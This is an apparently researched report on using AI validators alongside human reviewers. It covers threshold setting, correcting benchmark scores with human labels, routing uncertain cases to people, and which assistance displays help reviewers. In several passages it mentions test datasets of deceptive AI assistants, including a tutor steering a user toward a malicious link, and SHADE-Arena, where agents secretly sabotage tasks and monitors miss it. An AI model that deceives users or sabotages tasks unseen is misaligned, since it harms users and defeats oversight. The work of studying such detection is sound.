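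The test also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold beforehand. A threshold that rejects exactly 5% of a known-valid sample will reject more than 5% of new valid answers about half the time, because the sample may contain easier answers than usual. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed in simulations that setting the threshold this way does not keep the true error rate within the cap. Their method uses the ranked scores to pick a more cautious threshold, which keeps the probability that the true rate exceeds the cap within a chosen limit. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains, this requires a minimum number of held-out cases. For a 5% cap and 95% confidence, the minimum is again 59.

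Nie and colleagues took this precaution only in their fairer check on Putnam problems, where they used 100 other valid solutions to set the threshold. They accepted a 10% risk of exceeding the cap, so with a 5% cap, at most one of the 100 solutions could score above the threshold, rather than five. The results for caps of 5% and 10% were as follows.

| FNR cap | Method | Valid solutions rejected, of 50 | Invalid solutions rejected, of 58 |
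|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 | 45 |
| 10% | Voting | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 | 47 |

Voting rejected nothing under the 5% cap because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received "reject" votes in all 16 runs, so no score was high enough to serve as a threshold. Its TNR was 0% under this cap and 29% under the looser one, compared with 38% and 46% in the main results. OSVerify's TNRs of 78% and 81% were no worse than in the main results. Choosing thresholds on the test data had therefore inflated voting's results but not OSVerify's, at least on Putnam problems. The check is still small, and two rejections among 50 are compatible with a true FNR of up to 12%. It also included no valid proofs written by AI.

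### Estimating a model's overall score

Sometimes a developer only needs to know what share of the answers are valid, not which ones. Examples are the base rate in the review-cost formula and a model's score on a benchmark. People can estimate this share by checking a random sample of answers, and AI verdicts on the remaining answers may let them use a smaller sample.

If a score relies on AI verdicts alone, a validator that passes too many answers will inflate it, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong score look more precise. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems using scores from a language model. The 95% confidence intervals based on those scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

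Uncorrected verdicts can reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions when every model under evaluation correctly answers every question the validator gets right, plus some others. If the validator scores the models against its own answers, it marks each of those additional correct answers as a mistake, so the best model ranks last.

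**Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human-checked sample to correct the AI's average. Counting a valid or passed answer as 1 and any other as 0, the estimate is:

*estimated score = AI pass rate on the unchecked answers + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the checked answers*

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers. The validator judges all of them, and people check a random 200. Their verdicts on those 200 compare as follows.

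| | Validator passes | Validator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Invalid answers | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

People found 60% of the sample valid, while the validator passed 71%, so its pass rate was 11 percentage points too high. If it passes 70% of the 9,800 unchecked answers, the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%. This is one point below the human figure because the validator passed a slightly smaller share of the unchecked answers, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average.

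The correction also reduces the estimate's 95% margin of error from ±6.8 points with the human sample alone to ±5.6. People would have to check almost 300 answers to reach that precision without the validator.

If the validator is poor, the basic formula can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore gives the AI verdicts an adjustable weight, which is larger when they track human verdicts more closely. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 59.3% with a margin of ±5.2 points, as precise as about 340 human labels. In practice, the weight has to be estimated from the same few human labels, which makes very small samples risky. The software that accompanies Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over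 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels.

Adding AI verdicts increases precision only up to a limit. Each human label can become worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.42, so the limit is about 1.7. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns this relationship into a planning rule. A study that would normally need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if ρ² is 0.70 and the AI rates 2,000 items. More AI ratings could not reduce that number below 60. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a validator is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

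The checked answers must also be a suitable sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that confidence intervals become too narrow when the labels used for the correction were already used to train the predictor. They also found that every method they tested was biased when the chance of having a label depended on the missing outcome itself. A screening pipeline's review records aren't a suitable sample either, because reviewers never see the answers the pipeline rejects.

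### When the validator is no better than the model

People most need help when evaluating a new model that may be better than any available validator. Dorner and colleagues proved that in that case, AI verdicts can save at most half of the human labelling.

The proof first shows that no unbiased method has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, if the method uses only a random sample of human verdicts, the matching AI verdicts, and any number of further AI verdicts. The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) therefore applies to all such methods.

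It remains to find how large ρ² can be. Let *b* be the model's true score and *A* the share of its answers on which the validator agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues proved that:

*if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, so each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 labels*

A validator that passes every answer agrees with people on exactly the valid ones, so its agreement rate is *b*. The theorem's condition therefore covers validators that agree with people no more often than this one does. Such validators can still be useful. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the validator rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. It agrees with people on 90% of the answers, the same rate as if it passed everything, but half of its rejections are correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth up to 1.8 labels used without the validator. If the validator always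 rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, this value approaches 2 as the model's score approaches 100%.

A high agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how much labelling a validator can save. If 90% of a model's answers are valid, a validator that passes 90% of them at random will agree with people 82% of the time and give the right overall score, but its verdicts will not help identify the valid answers. Arawjo gives a practical example in which a validator with "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a difference that looked highly significant but was false.

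The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The human verdict is either right or wrong. The AI may give a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but Dorner and colleagues proved that version only for prediction-powered inference.
- People check a simple random sample of answers.
- The method must learn the validator's errors from this sample, without knowing its error rates in advance.
- The validator agrees with people no more often than the model is right. This is a natural way to describe a model that outperforms its validator only if judging an answer is about as hard as giving one.

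The limit rises if the validator is better than the model. If the validator makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label could be worth up to four. The theorem also allows large savings on tasks such as Sudoku, where checking is much easier than answering. But a better validator does not guarantee a large saving. In the numerical example, the validator agreed with people on 83% of answers from a model that scored about 60%, so the original limit did not apply, but the gain was only 1.7.

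Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest gains in experiments with 2024 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the validator answered each question itself and passed the model's answer if the two matched. Even when the validator was somewhat stronger than the model, the best possible gain was below two in almost every case, and often well below it. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the validator's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain stayed below two for models about as strong as the validator or stronger.

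The theorem does not cover a search for rare discoveries, because the model's score there is far below 50%. AI verdicts can be worth even less in such a search. With a base rate of 2%, an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 58%, ρ² is only 0.02, so each human label is worth 1.02 labels without the validator. The same validator cuts the readings per discovery from 50 to 23, but it barely helps estimate the base rate. The answers it passes are still overwhelmingly invalid, so its verdicts correlate only weakly with the human ones.

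### Extensions of the two-label limit

Later work has extended these methods and relaxed some of the assumptions. Gao and colleagues applied the correction to the difference between two systems. The share of human labels saved is then about the squared correlation between the human and AI score differences, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the validator's true and false positive rates into the estimate itself. If those rates are known from elsewhere, they add information that the theorem excludes. But a validator's error rates can change from one model to the next, so rates measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one.

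Another approach is to change which answers people check. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by AI score, drew human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and weighted each group's average by that size. They tested this on three collections of human preferences and on 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. With this sampling, the best fixed correction in their main comparisons reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. This makes sense because the sampling already uses most of the information in the AI scores. When the AI gives only a pass-or-reject verdict, splitting the human labels proportionally between passed and rejected answers is about as precise as using the best-weighted correction.

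People can also check more answers in the groups where human verdicts vary most. In the discovery example, nearly all the valid answers are among those that passed. Taking about four fifths of the labels from that group would make each label worth roughly 1.55 labels instead of 1.02. But choosing this split requires already knowing the validator's error rates. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling can increase the error when the AI is confident about answers on which human verdicts vary.

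Liu and colleagues also tried learning the split from a small pilot sample and moderating it to avoid extreme choices. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The resulting 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. They therefore recommend proportional sampling as the starting point. They also warn that reducing the error in each system's score does not always make the best system easier to identify.

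## Dividing cases between the AI and people

A team that needs a verdict on every answer but can't have people check them all can use routing, which sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Correcting an overall score with human labels is not enough here, because it does not show which of the unchecked answers are valid.

### How confidence-based routing works

Jain and colleagues built a typical version for checking single sentences from Gemini's answers. Their validator was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Routing then takes five steps:

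1. **Sample.** The validator checks the same sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of the outputs pass an automatic format check.
2. **Measure agreement.** The most common verdict becomes the validator's verdict, and the share of outputs that agree with it becomes its confidence. If 25 of 33 outputs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.76.
3. **Calibrate.** The team compares confidence with accuracy on cases with known answers. About 80% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, and if only 65% are, the team rescales the scores. Jain and colleagues found the raw scores accurate enough to use unchanged.
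4. **Choose a threshold.** The team tries different thresholds on known cases and keeps the one that makes the combined verdicts most accurate.
5. **Route.** The team accepts verdicts above the threshold and sends the other cases to people.

Rescaling the AI's confidence scores matters when a team compares them with a person's confidence, or wants to know how many errors to expect among the accepted verdicts. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a single threshold separate good verdicts from bad ones.

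Routing on the AI's confidence alone is a form of **selective prediction**, in which a model gives a verdict only when it is likely enough to be right. In a related approach, **learning to defer**, developers train the routing rule on past human decisions as well as the AI's, so the rule can account for whether a person would do better on a case.

A team can also choose the threshold to cap the error rate among accepted verdicts, much as a screening team caps the FNR. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for factual answers, but has an uncertain AI judge search the web and try again before the case goes to a person. Such caps depend on errors becoming less likely as confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that this assumption fails when a judge has to pick the best of many answers instead of comparing two.

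### A gain of 1.6 points in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They could search the web but had no AI help in this test, and the researchers had not selected them for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings from these reviewers.

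When people decided the sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, routing reached the 89.3% mentioned earlier. The validator alone reached 87.7%, and the raters' majority vote reached 80.6%.

The whole gain in accuracy came from 280 sentences, 14.6% of the set. The validator was right on 60.5% of them and the raters' majority on 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 points. Overall accuracy therefore rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points. The published percentages imply the following counts.

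| Validator's confidence | Sentences | Errors, validator alone | Errors with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Total | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

The validator handled about 85% of the sentences without human review. Sending only the rest to people raised accuracy by 8.7 points compared with having people rate everything, but 7.1 of those points came from the validator being more accurate than the raters. More than half of the validator's errors were in confident verdicts that nobody would have checked, so even if people had made no mistakes on their 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

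The gain may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. However, it doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the validator alone. The accuracy of the raters' majority is less certain, because the main text gives 80.6% and an appendix gives 84.7%.

In a later round, individual raters had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Routing with the same threshold then reached 90.3% accuracy, again without AI help. Better reviewers can therefore increase the gain even if the validator stays the same. Jain and colleagues point out that most work on learning to defer ignores this because it treats human skill as fixed.

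### A gain of 0.4 points on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether routing also works outside fact-checking. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included factual questions, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, comprehension questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. For most items, the AI and the people answered a question themselves instead of judging someone else's answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about validators.

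GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The human answers came from 420 Prolific participants who had experience evaluating AI models but were not experts in the subjects. They could use the web and other AI tools but were instructed not to rely on AI alone. The analysis used up to three human answers per item.

The researchers left one source out of the routing test because GPT-5-mini was already right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, then measured the result on the other 952, which is fairer than choosing thresholds on the test items.

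GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or 660 correct answers instead of 656. The four-answer difference could easily be luck, and the researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

### The ceiling on routing

Routing can fix an AI error only if the person gets the case right. It can also do damage by replacing a correct AI answer with a wrong human one. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express the result as a sum:

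*accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + share of all cases sent to people where only the person is right − share of all cases sent to people where only the AI is right*

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. From this and the two accuracy figures, we can calculate how often both were right, both were wrong, and only the AI was right.

| | People right | People wrong |
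|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A perfect router would use the human answer only in the 8.9% of cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, and would reach about 77.8% accuracy. The tested rules gained 0.4 of those 8.9 percentage points. Sending cases to people at random would have lowered accuracy, because people would have replaced about three correct AI answers with wrong ones for every AI error they fixed.

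The ceiling was low partly because people and the AI tended to fail on the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of items (0.499 × 0.311). On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, both scored below 20%, and sending a question from one to the other rarely helped.

### Why confidence did not find the right cases

Routing uncertain cases to people helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people are more accurate than the AI on the cases it is unsure about. Both conditions held in the fact-checking study, where the validator's accuracy fell as its confidence fell. Human accuracy fell less, so people were more accurate than the validator on the uncertain sentences.

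In the broader study, the conditions failed on different tasks. On the deception transcripts, people and the AI often made different errors, so dividing the cases between them could have improved accuracy, but the AI's confidence didn't show which cases should go to people. Xu and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. They tried 39 ways of calculating confidence from GPT-5-mini's answers, and none did noticeably better than chance on 306 deception transcripts. On SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but still highly confident.

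Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help decide which cases to send to a person. A model that reports 77% confidence on every case and is right on 77% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

On many other tasks, low confidence did point to likely AI errors, but people did no better on those items. The researchers selected the tenth of items from each source on which the AI was least confident, or the fifth for logic and reasoning puzzles. On the 122 selected items in the test set, GPT-5-mini was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. Sending all of them to people would have lost three correct answers, whereas sending low-confidence items to people in the fact-checking study gained about 30.

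### What explains the difference between the studies

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Three of the four answers that Xu and colleagues gained came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people can look up online. Accuracy on that set rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the improvement that Jain and colleagues found. Three answers out of 180 are weak evidence, but the match suggests that the original result was not specific to one model or one group of raters. In FACTS Search, every question that only people got right could be answered with a single, simple search.

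Disagreement between a person and an AI is more useful when only two verdicts are possible, because a person who disagrees with a mistaken AI must then be right. On an open-ended question, both can be wrong in different ways.

People also trailed the AI by a wider margin in the broader study (19 points, compared with seven in the fact-checking study). Each majority vote combined fewer answers, and many questions required expertise that the participants lacked. Specialists might have produced a much larger gain on graduate-level science, but neither study tested them.

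### Routing with newer models

Shi and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, mostly about safety. Participants judged whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or which reply suits a user better. The 416 participants, recruited through Prolific, together gave each item at least three unassisted ratings. The three studies are not fully independent, since Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them.

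People and AI were now almost equally accurate, and perfect routing would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The table gives the percentage accuracy of people working without AI help on each study's test items.

| Study and model | AI alone | Human majority | Best routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7 | 80.6 | 89.3 | – |
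| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 68.9 | 49.9 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 79.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 78.1 |

The best rules gained about 0.9 points with either model, a statistically significant improvement. These rules may improve accuracy, but they don't save human work, because people must rate every item before the AI's confidence can be compared with the agreement among the raters. A threshold on the AI's confidence alone gained 0.7 points with Sonnet and 0.2 with Gemini, and neither gain was statistically significant.

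Dividing cases between the AI and people does not always improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing, including some in which people had AI help. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, human or AI.

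Confident errors were again the main obstacle on safety tasks. In 39 cases, all of Sonnet's answers accepted an unsafe household task that the human majority correctly refused. A router based on agreement among the model's answers keeps the AI's wrong verdict in all 39.

A router could instead assign cases by their content. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were better at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing a user into revealing a researcher's email address, and the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether the AI or a person should answer it. On average, this router scored about one point below the AI alone and 15 points below perfect routing. It beat the AI on one deception dataset, but people alone scored higher than both. The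 patterns from the earlier study apparently did not hold for the new tasks.

Routers trained on the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did not solve the problem either. One learned from past cases to predict whether people or the model would be right, but it sent 95.8% of the questions to people. It beat both people alone and the model alone on some datasets, but not consistently.

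### What happens as models improve

A better model leaves less for people to correct. On FACTS Search, the two newer models were paired with the same human majority, which was right on 80.4% of the test questions. Sonnet scored 81.2%, and routing raised this by up to five points. Gemini scored 89.2%, and the best routing rule added only 0.4 points. Perfect routing would have added ten points to Sonnet's score but only four to Gemini's.

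Sending cases to people can raise accuracy by no more than the AI's error rate. GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time on the questions that Xu and colleagues left out, so even perfect routing and review could have added only 1.7 percentage points there. Shi and colleagues likewise excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or higher. Their results therefore overstate how much people could improve accuracy on tasks that models already do well.

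Theoretical work also suggests that the gain from combining people and AI may be temporary. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and finds that the pair can outperform either one alone only within a range of AI capability. That range narrows as their information overlaps more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found in tests on real forecasting questions that current models' errors were not different enough from people's to guarantee a gain, and that prompting the models to make different errors helped little.

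Whether people remain useful depends on which errors they make as well as on their average accuracy. Shi and colleagues compared pairing Sonnet or Gemini with people to pairing the two models with each other. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% between either model and people. People were slightly less accurate than both models, yet they could correct more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini could on seven of the eight datasets.

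## Choosing what the reviewer sees

Routing sends reviewers the cases the AI validator is least sure about. A team can give them AI help on those cases, but the help comes from the same validator that was unsure. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people working alone were more accurate than the validator on low-confidence sentences, so a reviewer who just followed the validator would do worse. Whether the help is worth giving depends largely on which parts of the validator's work the reviewer sees.

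The fact-checking validator writes a structured report on each sentence, and the researchers could show or hide each part:

- **Search results:** the validator's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotes it selected from those extracts. A program checks that each quote is word for word.
- **Reasoning:** the factual claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether the evidence supports each one.
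- **Verdict:** accurate or inaccurate.
- **Confidence:** a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".
- **Arguments for both sides:** two full reports, one concluding that the sentence is accurate and the other that it is inaccurate.

Search results and evidence save the reviewer some searching but leave the judgment to them. Reasoning and a verdict offer a ready-made judgment.

### Ten groups, nine displays

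In their second wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of displaying help with a tenth condition that offered none. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. The main analysis covers the 280 low-confidence sentences that routing leaves to people. Everyone who received help read warnings that it might be misleading.

Only search results with evidence significantly raised the accuracy of individual ratings, from 67.3% without assistance to 73.3%. (One caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the appendix and the results below support 67.3%.) Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with arguments for both sides. All six displays with some mix of reasoning, verdict and confidence led to slightly higher accuracy than no assistance, but none of those differences was significant.

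This is moderately strong evidence at best. If none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ this clearly from the unassisted group could still be up to about 19%. The Evidence display also did not perform significantly better than most of the other displays. The better reason to take the result seriously is the pattern that appears when the sentences are split by whether the validator's verdict was right.

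| Display | All 280 sentences | Validator right | Validator wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Reasoning with a verdict helped people more than evidence did when the validator was right, but made them less accurate than chance when it was wrong. The validator was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Evidence helped less but did no harm, and the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant.

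Jain and colleagues suggest that a validator's evidence may be sound even when its verdict is wrong. For example, the validator might find a page with the correct date but misread it. A reviewer who sees only the quote from that page can still read it correctly.

Telling people that the validator was unsure did little to protect them from its mistakes. Its confidence never exceeded 62% on these sentences, yet when it was wrong, people who saw that figure with the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than the unassisted group. People who saw the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also did significantly worse. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, but that doesn't show it is harmless.

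Showing reviewers arguments for both sides neither helped them when the validator was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Reviewers may have ignored the arguments because this display had twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers also had not trained the validator to argue both sides.

The table also gives a rough rule for when to show a verdict. Compared with showing evidence alone, showing reasoning and a verdict raises reviewers' accuracy by about 7 points when the validator is right and lowers it by about 19 when the validator is wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the fuller display would be better only where the validator is right at least 74% of the time. Routing sends people the cases where the validator is right less often than that. On the easier cases, assisted people were less accurate than the validator, so a team would do better to accept its verdicts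 there.

### The gain disappeared with practice

To see what evidence could add to routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people who saw search results and evidence. A majority vote of these ratings was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first wave. Combining these votes with the validator's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy overall, two percentage points more than routing had reached without assistance.

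Some of the two-point gain probably came from practice. The unassisted ratings dated from the first wave, and everyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the later one. The third wave allowed a fairer comparison by running a new unassisted experiment alongside three assisted ones, with an average of 471 people in each. Unassisted individuals in that wave were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the second-wave raters who were given evidence.

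Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy when people decided the 280 sentences by majority vote and the validator decided the rest.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
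| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the validator's own 87.7% in every row. The researchers also tried varying the display by confidence level, but this was no better than using one display throughout.

The validator's benefit probably disappeared because the raters, who at first lacked the skill to find good sources, learned to find them themselves, so its quotes then added little while its verdicts could still mislead them. Some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so the study doesn't show how much practice it takes for the benefit to disappear.

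### Showing the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 test items, the accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from participants adopting correct suggestions. On the 46 items the model answered correctly, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. Participants adopted 77% of the model's correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones.

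Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although people did no worse than they would have alone, even when the model was wrong. It would not count as over-reliance under the fact-checking study's stricter standard, which requires accuracy to fall. But most of the model's errors remained. A majority vote also reduced the benefit to about three points (from 35.2% to 38.5%), and routing with this help did no better on the full test set than routing without it.

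The suggestions worked best when they made an answer easier to check. With questions about a long story, people could use a suggested answer to decide what to look for in the text. A nearly right suggestion could also help, because people could correct it. But on tedious logic problems, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working through the steps. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

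### Splitting a question into subtasks

In the second method, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. When its confidence in a subtask was below 0.8, a person had to answer it. The model then combined everything into a final answer. According to the paper's description of the interface, people saw the model's proposed answers, but according to its analysis of over-reliance, they did not.

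The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using majority votes for people.

| Task (test items) | People alone | AI alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search, factual questions (20) | 45.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| QuALITY, long stories (16) | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (11) | 0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| BIG-Bench, mainly reasoning puzzles (46) | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (12) | 50.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
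| Three deception datasets (17) | 52.9 | 82.4 | 0 |
| All (122) | 35.2 | 37.7 | 29.5 |

The method helped most clearly on factual questions that require several separate lookups. People answered almost half of those subtasks and could search for each fact on its own. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so the result is essentially the model's own score, and the 25-point improvement is weak evidence about human checking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement amounts to two questions.

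On the deception datasets, the subtasks left out the main question. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions like this right, so a score of zero suggests the final answers did not address the question at all.

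A validator that splits a proof or report into parts could fail in the same way. Each part may pass even though the whole doesn't answer the question, and a reviewer who sees only the uncertain parts can't notice this. So the reviewer also needs to see the original question and the complete answer, and the list of subtasks should include judging the answer as a whole. Another weakness appeared on some GPQA Diamond questions, where the model was confident about every subtask and requested no human input, but its final answer was wrong.

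### The cost of checking

People may follow an AI because checking it takes effort, and a short explanation can make checking seem unnecessary. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking 162 people to judge whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from science news articles. One group received the full article, another the three passages that best matched the answer, and another only an AI-written explanation. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong.

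| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Valid answers accepted | Invalid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who relied on explanations missed about 60% of the errors. Their overall accuracy was respectable only because most of the answers were valid. If only 20% of the answers were valid and the error rates stayed the same, they would be right 52% of the time, compared with 77% for people with the full article and 81% for those with passages. Explanations that seem adequate for quality control could therefore work poorly when reviewers are searching for rare valid answers.

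The experiment was an unfavorable test of explanations because the researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. A validator that looks for faults should do better on average, but when it accepts an invalid answer, its explanation will also defend the error.

Passages were a good compromise for short facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over passages was not significant. Three passages may leave out something the reviewer needs. People given passages also rejected more valid answers than the other groups did, perhaps because they could not find full support for them.

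Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who were at least 80% accurate. The bonus made raters slower, but it didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or stop them from following wrong verdicts. By contrast, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile.

All nine displays in the fact-checking study also increased the time per sentence, and search results alone increased it most. The evidence display improved novices' judgments but required more work per case, so it probably won't save a team time.

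### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Reviewers who judge an answer before seeing the AI's assessment can compare the two. In the fact-checking study, the AI's report appeared above the sentence and the rating scale, so raters could read it before forming their own opinion. This order may have caused some of the harm from verdicts, but the study did not vary it.

Research on shopping suggests that the order in which people see information affects their judgments. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products on Amazon. The summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either order. People also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. The study measured opinions about products,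 so it doesn't show which order leads to more correct judgments, but it gives a reason to show reviewers the source before the AI's interpretation.

Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate.

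Explaining an AI's prediction after showing it may not help people decide whether to accept the prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on visual puzzles saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

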